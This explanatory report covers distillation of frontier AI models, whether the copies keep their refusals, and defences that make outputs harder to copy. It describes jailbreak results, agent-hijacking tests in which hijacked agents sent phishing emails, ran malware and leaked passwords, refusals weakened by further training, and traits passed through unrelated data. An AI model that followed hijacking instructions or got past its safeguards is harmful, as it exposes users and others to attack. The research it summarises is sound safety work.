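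In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) used a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as the teacher and had only its text to work with. The students were small open-weight models that had to complete tasks in a web browser. Each student first imitated the teacher's successful runs and then attempted the training tasks itself. For each failure, GPT-5.5 found the earliest mistake and rewrote the student's reasoning and actions from that point on. The student then trained on the corrected runs.

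At first this worked less well than it should have. To find out why, Ishmam and Marino measured the perplexity of the corrections, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens to which the student gives probabilities $p$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the student would certainly have written the same text, and a perplexity of 10 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The teacher's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own writing. The difference was largest in the reasoning, where it reached a factor of about ten, and much smaller in the actions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces perplexity wherever it is high, so most of the training taught the student to imitate the teacher's wording, and very little taught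 it to make the better decision.

Ishmam and Marino showed GPT-5.5 samples of the student's writing and had it write the corrections in that style. They also gave more weight to the sentences that made the right action more likely. On a set of reconstructed websites, a 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 1.0% to 41.1%, while the teacher scored 70.9%. When GPT-5.5 wrote the corrections in its own style, the student reached 33.0%. Reinforcement learning without these corrections reached 30.4%.

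Very strong reasoners often make poor teachers for small models, perhaps because their text is too far from anything the student would write. One method on one kind of task can't settle the matter, and some of the results are puzzling. A student with 9 billion parameters reached 34.6%, which was worse than the student with 4 billion. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5.5 as the editor, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 33.3%, and with an open Qwen model as the editor it reached 26.9%. Copiers evidently have to try out teachers, and the published results don't include the cost of the failed trials.

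### Copying without training

Some of what a strong agent does can be written down as instructions. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) uses such instructions to teach a student model without changing its weights. The teacher and the student attempt the same tasks. Another model compares each pair of attempts and extracts up to three lessons, such as a check that the teacher makes and the student skips. The software merges the lessons into one document, called a skill, which the student reads before every new task.

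On a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap closed model, scored 25.3% by itself and 69.7% with the skill. Its teacher, the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 78.5%, so the skill closed about 84% of the gap. Analyzing 99 practice tasks cost $3.28, and Luna remained 8.3 times cheaper to run than Terra. Across three kinds of task and several pairs of models, the method closed between 75% and 95% of the gap between student and teacher.

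Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight student on a teacher's spreadsheet runs. After one pass through the data, it scored between 49.5% and 55.5%, while the same student with a skill scored 75.5%. Further passes raised the fine-tuned student's score to at most 72.3%. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, repeated fine-tuning did slightly better than the skill.

The 84% figure needs a caveat because the researchers had given the teacher a ready-made skill document. They did this to widen the gap between the two GPT models, which were too close for a useful comparison. The analyst never saw the document, but part of the teacher's advantage had already been written down, and that is presumably the easiest kind of advantage to pass on in writing. The teacher had no such document in the chess experiments, where a skill drawn from Claude Sonnet 5 raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from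 41.2% to 52.5% of puzzles solved. This closed 75% of the gap to the teacher's 56.2%.

*Reason Wide, Not Deep*, a Microsoft study by Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives a better idea of what a written skill can't do. It compared two modes of the closed model GPT-5.4-mini, one that reasons before it acts and a cheaper one that doesn't, and did not involve copying anyone else's model. Claude Sonnet 5 read records of the cheaper mode's attempts and wrote a skill for each kind of task, at a cost of no more than $2.44.

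Many of the failures had simple causes. In simulated customer service for a shop, the cheap mode kept looking up customers with an email address it had made up. This accounted for 94% of its tool errors, and a one-sentence rule addresses it. On household tasks, the skill raised the cheap mode's score from 56.7% to 78.7%, above the reasoning mode's 71.3%. In technical support for a phone company, the skill raised the score from 19.2% to 33.3%, still below the reasoning mode's 45.0%. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to long chains of detail that vary by customer and that no fixed set of rules can cover.

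A skill therefore transfers procedure but, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, can't give a student deeper calculation or better perception than the student already has. This kind of copying is still awkward for regulators, because there is no new model and no training run to measure. The copier may not even need its own model, since the student can be another company's product.

### How much open models gain in practice

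All these experiments start with a student model that is poor at the task. The companies that build the best open-weight models start with much stronger models and train them much more, so the gain from a teacher could be quite different. Lambert's August 2026 account covers these companies.

Lambert disputes the claim that Chinese developers distil the strongest American models during reinforcement learning and that this matters more and more. He argues that a model such as Claude Fable would be far too expensive to use at that scale, and that models that grade answers in reinforcement learning give messy results. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude's outputs in something of this kind. Lambert replies that there were very few samples, which were probably used to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment.

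Lambert thinks distillation matters earlier, when a developer is giving a model its first reasoning habits. The developer extracts reasoning traces from the API against the provider's wishes and trains on them directly. This would also explain why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, since a model that learns to predict Claude's text picks up its recurring phrases. Lambert considers such data very hard to use without the traces. Penaloza and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for small agents.

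The largest benefit probably comes when a model enters a field where it has been weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A developer that is behind could collect a frontier model's answers to physics problems and use them as a starting point for its own training. He doubts that recent Chinese models gained much from the newest teacher models, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came too early for Claude Fable 5 to have had much influence on them.

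He expects the gain from distillation to keep shrinking. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, imitation accounted for a much larger part of what a model gained after pre-training. Good open-weight models can now also serve as teachers. They may even be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them and inspect their internals. A follower who uses them doesn't need a closed company's API.

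Lambert gives no measurements, so his view is an informed opinion, but it is compatible with the experiments. DeepSeek's student models improved greatly because they had done no reinforcement learning, so they had more to gain than a model that has already been through months of it. If he is right, a developer that loses access to closed models would lose a head start in new fields but keep most of its general ability.

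### Breadth, unfamiliar tasks and scale

The table sets out the main results, with the share of the gap that each student closed.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Test | Before | After | Teacher's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad imitation | ChatGPT (closed) | LLaMA, 13 billion | Wikipedia facts | 20 | 15 | 31 | None |
| Gudibande and colleagues, narrow imitation | ChatGPT (closed) | LLaMA, 13 billion | Wikipedia facts | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
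| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 (open) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | AIME | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 (open) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | GPQA | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, without the "Wait" trick | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (closed) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | AIME | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| Penaloza and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Shop service | 3.4 | 31.1 | 51.3 | 58% |
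| Penaloza and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | Qwen3, 8 billion | Airline service | 6.4 | 12.0 | 40.0 | 17% |
| Ishmam and Marino | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | Reconstructed websites | 1.0 | 41.1 | 70.9 | 57% |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Spreadsheets | 25.3 | 69.7 | 78.5 | About 84% |

Most of the high figures come from tests that closely resemble the training material. The two rows for Penaloza and colleagues are for the same student, which was trained on customer service for a shop. It closed 58% of the gap on new shop tasks but only 17% on customer service for an airline, where the work is similar but the rules and tools are different. The 17% is rough because the test had 50 airline tasks and results varied widely between training runs, but it is clearly much lower than 58%.

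Web agents had a similar problem. Ishmam and Marino's 4-billion-parameter student kept most of its ability when the design of the reconstructed websites changed, scoring between 35% and 39%. But on the live web, their students completed fewer than 8% of the tasks, and most of the tasks they completed were easy. Students trained with other methods did even worse.

Skill in one field is also a poor predictor of skill in another. Penaloza and colleagues tested a Llama model distilled from R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day. It scored zero on travel planning and on both kinds of customer service, and it failed even when its prompt included a successful agent's actions. A Qwen3 model of the same size, with no extra training, completed 23.6% of the travel plans.

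Some evidence points in the other direction. The 8-billion-parameter student that trained on shop tasks also improved on seven sets of questions that it had to answer with a search tool, presumably because it had learned something general about using tools. But none of these tests covers an ability that a government would want to restrict. Whether a copier could pick up a dangerous skill as easily as spreadsheet editing depends on how much of that skill is procedure and how much is knowledge that the base model lacks.

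The other large omission is scale. No student in the table with a stated size had more than 32 billion parameters, and the training sets from closed models held at most tens of thousands of examples. A collection as large as MiniMax's, which Anthropic put at more than 13 million exchanges, might supply the breadth that Gudibande and colleagues found missing in 2023. Or it might add very little to a model already trained for months with reinforcement learning, as Lambert's argument implies.

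To measure how much a rival's answers improve a model, a developer would have to train two large models in the same way, except that only one learned from those answers. Few companies could pay for that experiment. Those that collect answers against a provider's terms have an obvious reason not to publish the result. The provider can see what it sent through its API, but not how training on it affected the other company's model.

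## Tests of whether copies keep the original's safeguards

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a copy with a model's abilities but not its refusals could be easier to misuse. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026, it warned that such copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", though it described no test. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a stronger claim in an April memorandum, writing that copying campaigns let foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

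Kratsios's version requires intent, but Anthropic's doesn't, since safeguards can be missing simply because nobody copied or rebuilt them. In *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, Wei and Shu (2026) describe the general worry as "capability is more portable than control". A student model may nearly match its teacher's ability but refuse harmful requests much less consistently. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

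### Why refusals are easy to lose

A commercial model usually has safeguards at two levels. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and this behaviour is part of its weights. The provider also runs separate software on its servers to check requests and answers, and can close accounts. Distillation can't copy this second level, because customers see at most a blocked request.

A student could learn to refuse from the teacher's text, but only if its training examples include refusals. Anthropic says MiniMax's campaign targeted coding and the use of software tools. Ordinary requests of that kind rarely call for a refusal. A developer can also delete any refusals from the collected answers. A student that started as a base model will then rarely refuse unless its developer trains it to.

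A student that started as a finished assistant already refuses dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small assistants, each taught by a larger model from its own family, on about 15,000 harmless instructions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same assistants on the answers in the data set, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two of their four tests.

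| Student | Test | Before | After distillation | After fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

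Distillation weakened the refusals in every row, although nothing in the training material was harmful. Fine-tuning without a teacher also weakened them, slightly more than distillation did in half the rows, so much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind. Formatting also had a large effect. These figures are for training texts that contained special chat markers. Without the markers, Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2%, but the student was also less useful than the one trained with them.

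Training on a safe teacher's refusals can also backfire. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three open models harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering requests they should refuse. They trained the models on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for a Qwen model. A Llama model's small rise was within the noise. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

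An automatic grader classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, meaning that they carefully discussed a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help. When the team removed these answers from the training data, the loss of safety shrank and in some cases reversed. The student models may have learned to discuss sensitive subjects without learning what help o1-mini withholds.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

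A student model can also acquire traits that no reader could find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too (recounted in Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*). The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

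The proposed explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. The teacher is that model with slightly altered weights, and the alteration affects all of the teacher's output, including numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers can shift its weights in a similar direction, which also gives it the teacher's trait.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills can pass this way too. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, and it answered correctly 95.2% of the time. They then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A control student trained on the untouched base model's answers to the same questions didn't improve. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a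 small random neural network, passed only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities, which most API customers don't have.

Weakened refusals can spread through the same channel. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed the refusals of two teacher models to varying degrees by changing their internal states as they ran. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and students from the same models trained on the answers. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the share of harmful requests that a teacher answered before and after the change, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the shares for students trained on the normal and the altered teacher. The fraction of the damage that reached the student is

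$$\tau = \frac{s_1-s_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

With the strongest suppression, a Qwen teacher answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student answered 60%, compared with 6% for the normal teacher's student, so $\tau$ was 54/88, or about 0.61. For a Llama model, $\tau$ was 0.32. The normal teachers' students answered harmful requests at rates within two percentage points of their teachers' rates, a much better result than in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps training a model on its own kind of text changes its behavior less than training it on text from a larger related model.

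Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and uses less computing power. The effect also mostly disappeared when the standing instructions in the student's prompt changed between training and testing. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but found essentially none in Ministral.

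Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, even between models with different origins, though it was much weaker there. They compared each student's preference for an animal with the highest preference among control students. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs exceeded that maximum, and the median gain over the controls was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of runs exceeded it, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Most of these models had 160 million parameters. With models of about 7 billion parameters, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction.

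This channel is probably unimportant for someone copying a closed model. Claude's weights are secret, so an outside developer can't start from the same base model, and training on Claude's answers to coding questions is unlikely to pass on either its caution or its hidden flaws through this channel. The effect matters more to companies that distil their own models, because one compromised teacher model could weaken all the models distilled from it.

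### Government tests of the accused developers' models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

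CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to try to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

DeepSeek's later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better in an outside test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous field tested.

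The results are more mixed for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which was not among the developers that Anthropic accused in February. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. It seems to recognise malicious requests mainly by their wording. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

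The most direct accusation is against Kimi K3. Kratsios said in July 2026 that its developer, Moonshot, had distilled Claude Fable to build it (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. The institutes had switched off the outer filters on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so this test can't show how much better American safeguards are. It also covered only cyberattacks. CAISI's earlier evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included no jailbreaking tests.

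### Why these tests can't isolate distillation

The tests show that several of these models have weak safeguards, but not that copying weakened them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each decided how much safety training to do, and a developer that did very little would have produced an easily jailbroken model with or without Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, so if copying from Claude were the main cause, DeepSeek's models would probably not have had the worst results. DeepSeek may also have trained on other models' answers, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

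In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their outer filters on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as someone who downloads the weights would. That is a fair comparison of the risks to the public, but part of the difference in results comes from the filters rather than from how the models were trained.

As with gains in ability, isolating the effect of the teacher's answers on a copy's safeguards would require two training runs that differ only in those answers. The small experiments do something like this, but no one has published such a test for a frontier model.

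A teacher's safeguards might also limit what a copy can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is much weaker at cyberattacks than at general tasks because Claude's filters block advanced questions about them, leaving few such answers to train on. This is plausible but unproven. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in both cyber tasks and software engineering, yet Claude answers ordinary programming questions freely, so the trailing models may simply be worse at long, difficult technical work. Filters would also be an incomplete barrier, since training on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs can still raise a student's ability in a hazardous field.

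### Adding and removing safeguards

A copy can still be safe, because its developer can give it refusals of its own, for example through distillation. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that its developers had altered so heavily that it refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. The paper reports that the students learned the safety behaviour but showed no tendency to refuse too much on 805 harmless instructions.

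Chinese developers already decide what their models avoid. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable alternatives to sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. A developer that can train a model to avoid political subjects could also train it to refuse help with weapons, if it had a reason to.

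However, CAISI warns that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model they run themselves, and it describes its jailbreaking results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The warning also applies to gpt-oss, which OpenAI built and released itself. Once weights are public, even excellent safety training protects mainly against people who don't try to remove it. A developer that keeps a copy's weights private can add filters and close accounts, as Anthropic does.

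## Experiments on making model outputs harder to copy

A provider controls what text a copier receives, though not how the copier trains a student model on it. The provider can leave out its own model's reasoning, reword answers so that a student learns less from them, or mark answers so that it can later recognise a student trained on them. But whatever helps a customer follow an answer usually helps a student learn from it too.

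### Summaries in place of full reasoning

The main commercial APIs return a final answer and, at most, a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic has measured how much this hinders copying, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (2026). A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't tell what share of the possible gain was lost by using summaries.

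In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) do give the starting score, but for a much weaker student. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight base model, on the outputs of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The paper calls the commercial models' outputs summaries in its introduction and traces in its appendix.

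| Training material | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Outputs of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Outputs of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The jump on GSM8K is less alarming than it looks, because a copier hardly needs a commercial teacher for problems at this level. Question-answer pairs probably taught the student to state a result immediately, which such a small model can rarely do correctly when a problem takes several calculations. The longer outputs taught it to write out the steps, but any competent teacher can supply those. The same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH when trained on full traces from an open model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH, training on the commercial outputs raised scores by 1 to 5 points over training on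 answers alone, perhaps because a summary of a hard solution leaves out more of what the student needs to learn.

A summary of a model's reasoning keeps the main results and the order of the steps, but drops the false starts, the checks and most of the detailed working. A student model trained on it sees the steps but gets little practice in working through them. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a copier can add this practice afterwards through reinforcement learning. They trained the same small Llama model using an open teacher, so that they could compare full traces with material based on summaries. The student learned less from the summary-based material during imitation, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference on the harder problems. They got similar results with Claude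 Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

The explanation is again that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to strengthen. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A student model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning needs to make progress. At a 2% success rate, the chance is 73%. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation raised the chance of success over many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, even though reinforcement learning alone usually gave better accuracy on a single attempt. Combining the two gave the best accuracy. Mediocre imitation training can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning to build on, if it helps the student occasionally solve problems it never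 solved before.

These experiments covered only mathematics, and the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters. But most serious copiers would use reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations, including one of Anthropic's, for testing the student before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 8.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified might also shrink with further training.

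Summarizing a model's reasoning prevents honest users from checking all of it, though it helps keep the model from leaking passwords and other secrets. A provider could also shorten the answers, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that someone copying the model would use.

### Answers that teach less

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reasoning visible and changes its wording. As the teacher writes, the software favours tokens that the teacher considers likely but steers away from those that would help a student most. The provider doesn't know which student the copier has, so it estimates the benefit with a small stand-in model, the proxy student. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to a student of training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The method approximates the rule

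$$\pi_{\text{released}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}$$

where each $\pi$ is a model's probability of giving that answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda=0$ nothing changes. As $\lambda$ rises, the most instructive answers become rarer.

Early tests of such methods assumed a copier who trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues instead describe a game between two players. The provider moves first and chooses a released model, which must stay within a set distance of the original so that customers still get good answers. The copier then chooses how much weight to give each answer it has received, also within a limit. The provider tries to minimise, and the copier to maximise, the average value of the training material:

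$$\min_{\pi_{\text{released}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{used}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{used}}$ is the mix of answers the copier ends up training on. A passive copier leaves the mix as it is, while an adapting one relies more on useful answers and less on spoilt ones.

The same framework led the team to a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts. It treats an answer as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy student does, and it blends the two models' probabilities:

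$$\pi_{\text{released}}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}^{\,1-\gamma}\ \pi_{\text{proxy}}^{\,\gamma}$$

The provider deliberately makes its model write a little more like the weaker proxy. If the teacher gave one of two possible tokens a probability of 80% and the proxy gave it 10% (invented numbers), the released model would pick that token only 28% of the time with $\gamma=0.65$.

Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on an open teacher with 7 billion parameters, again with Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

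| Test | Defence | Teacher's score (%) | Passive copier's student (%) | Adapting copier's student (%) | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
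| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points, the passive copier's by 23, and the adapting copier's by only 5. The defence therefore harmed the provider's own customers about as much as it harmed the adapting copier. Even this result may overstate how well the defence works, because the adapting copier only reweighted the answers it already had. The extra computing time would also be a heavy burden on a company that serves millions of people.

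Test scores don't measure some of the harm to readability. When asked how many seats on a plane would stay empty, the teacher with antidistillation sampling repeated the word "raid" and restated the question without solving it. Product-of-Experts usually produced shorter and cleaner reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated as easier to check. Tuning also requires care. When the team replaced the proxy student with a smaller one without changing the strength of antidistillation sampling, the teacher's GSM8K score fell to 21%.

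Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, a student that also had reinforcement learning almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers, and it did better than a student that had reinforcement learning alone. Only the highest strength did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher useless to customers.

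Newer methods try to keep the reasoning readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates its changes on a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that it stays coherent and the changes are hard to detect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) notes that antidistillation sampling can produce a correct final answer after reasoning that switches into another language, so it looks for changes that keep the reasoning fluent.

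One method that rewrites finished reasoning traces mostly deletes the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that it cut the median trace from 240 words to 2. Its developers had reported that a student model's GSM8K score fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly, which made the method appear to avoid the trade-off between preventing copying and preserving the teacher's performance.

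### Marks that a student might inherit

A provider can also leave its answers just as instructive and try to show afterwards that someone trained on them. One way is a watermark, a slight statistical bias in the choice of words. In a common version, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens in a text come from the favoured halves, the test statistic is

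$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 550 of 1,000 tokens are favoured, $z$ is about 3.2, and a value that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand texts. A student model that had absorbed part of the bias would presumably show a smaller surplus of favoured tokens, but a longer sample can make up for that. Over 10,000 tokens, a favoured share of 51.6% gives the same $z$.

A slight bias should affect honest users very little, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing a text often destroys subtle patterns in it. A mark also isn't proof of direct copying. People post chatbot answers all over the web, so a developer's model might pick up the bias from ordinary web pages or from another company's student. The Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude carry an accidental mark with the same ambiguity. Allouah and colleagues class marking as a way to detect copying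 after the student already exists, so it could support a penalty but couldn't remove the abilities the student has gained.

### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

Summaries protect a model's reasoning only if copiers can't get the original. Claude's API sends the full reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, copiers were altering the surrounding conversation to expose the encrypted reasoning. The API now checks for changes to the earlier conversation and returns an error if it finds any. Anthropic first applied this check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and now applies it to every API account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several models, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning,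 or a linked account, can reuse it.

许 reports two further layers of protection. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false-positive rate that Anthropic puts below 0.1%. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since 24 September it has charged customers for blocked requests. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

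Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that the new methods cut the data copiers harvest by 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, specifies that this figure counts reasoning tokens. We can therefore infer little from it about summaries and final answers, which copiers can still collect. The figure would also exclude any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

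Cutting the data by 99% may also reduce what a student model learns by much less than 99%. A cut that size would have left MiniMax with 130,000 of its 13 million exchanges. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a student's score on a mathematics competition by training it on 1,000 well-chosen examples. Researchers could test the effect directly by training a student on the data copiers can still collect and measuring how much worse it does than one trained on the full set.

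These measures also cause problems for honest developers. Software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes the available tools midway may now cause errors. Developers can choose to drop the affected reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens they pay for. Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so a company short of revenue might prefer to do nothing.

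### Secretly worse answers for suspects

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI recommended a less visible measure than Anthropic's check, which returns an error message. In a joint advisory (2026) on large-scale copying by Chinese developers, they advise providers, among other measures, to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the agencies want providers to do this for requests flagged with high confidence, without telling the user.

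If only suspected copiers get altered answers, other customers keep the full quality and the provider avoids the extra computation on most of its traffic. Secrecy matters because a copier who gets an error can switch accounts at once, while one who gets slightly worse answers may train on them for weeks. But the same advisory says that Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. *The Distillation Game* found that a copier who can tell good answers from altered ones loses much less.

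The rarer copying is, the larger the share of altered answers that go to honest users. Suppose a detector catches every copying request and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones, the maximum rate Anthropic gives for its own classifier. If one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, then out of 10 million requests the detector flags 1,000 from copiers and about 10,000 from honest users, so honest users receive about ten of every eleven altered answers. If one request in 100 comes from a copier, honest users' share falls to about 9%.

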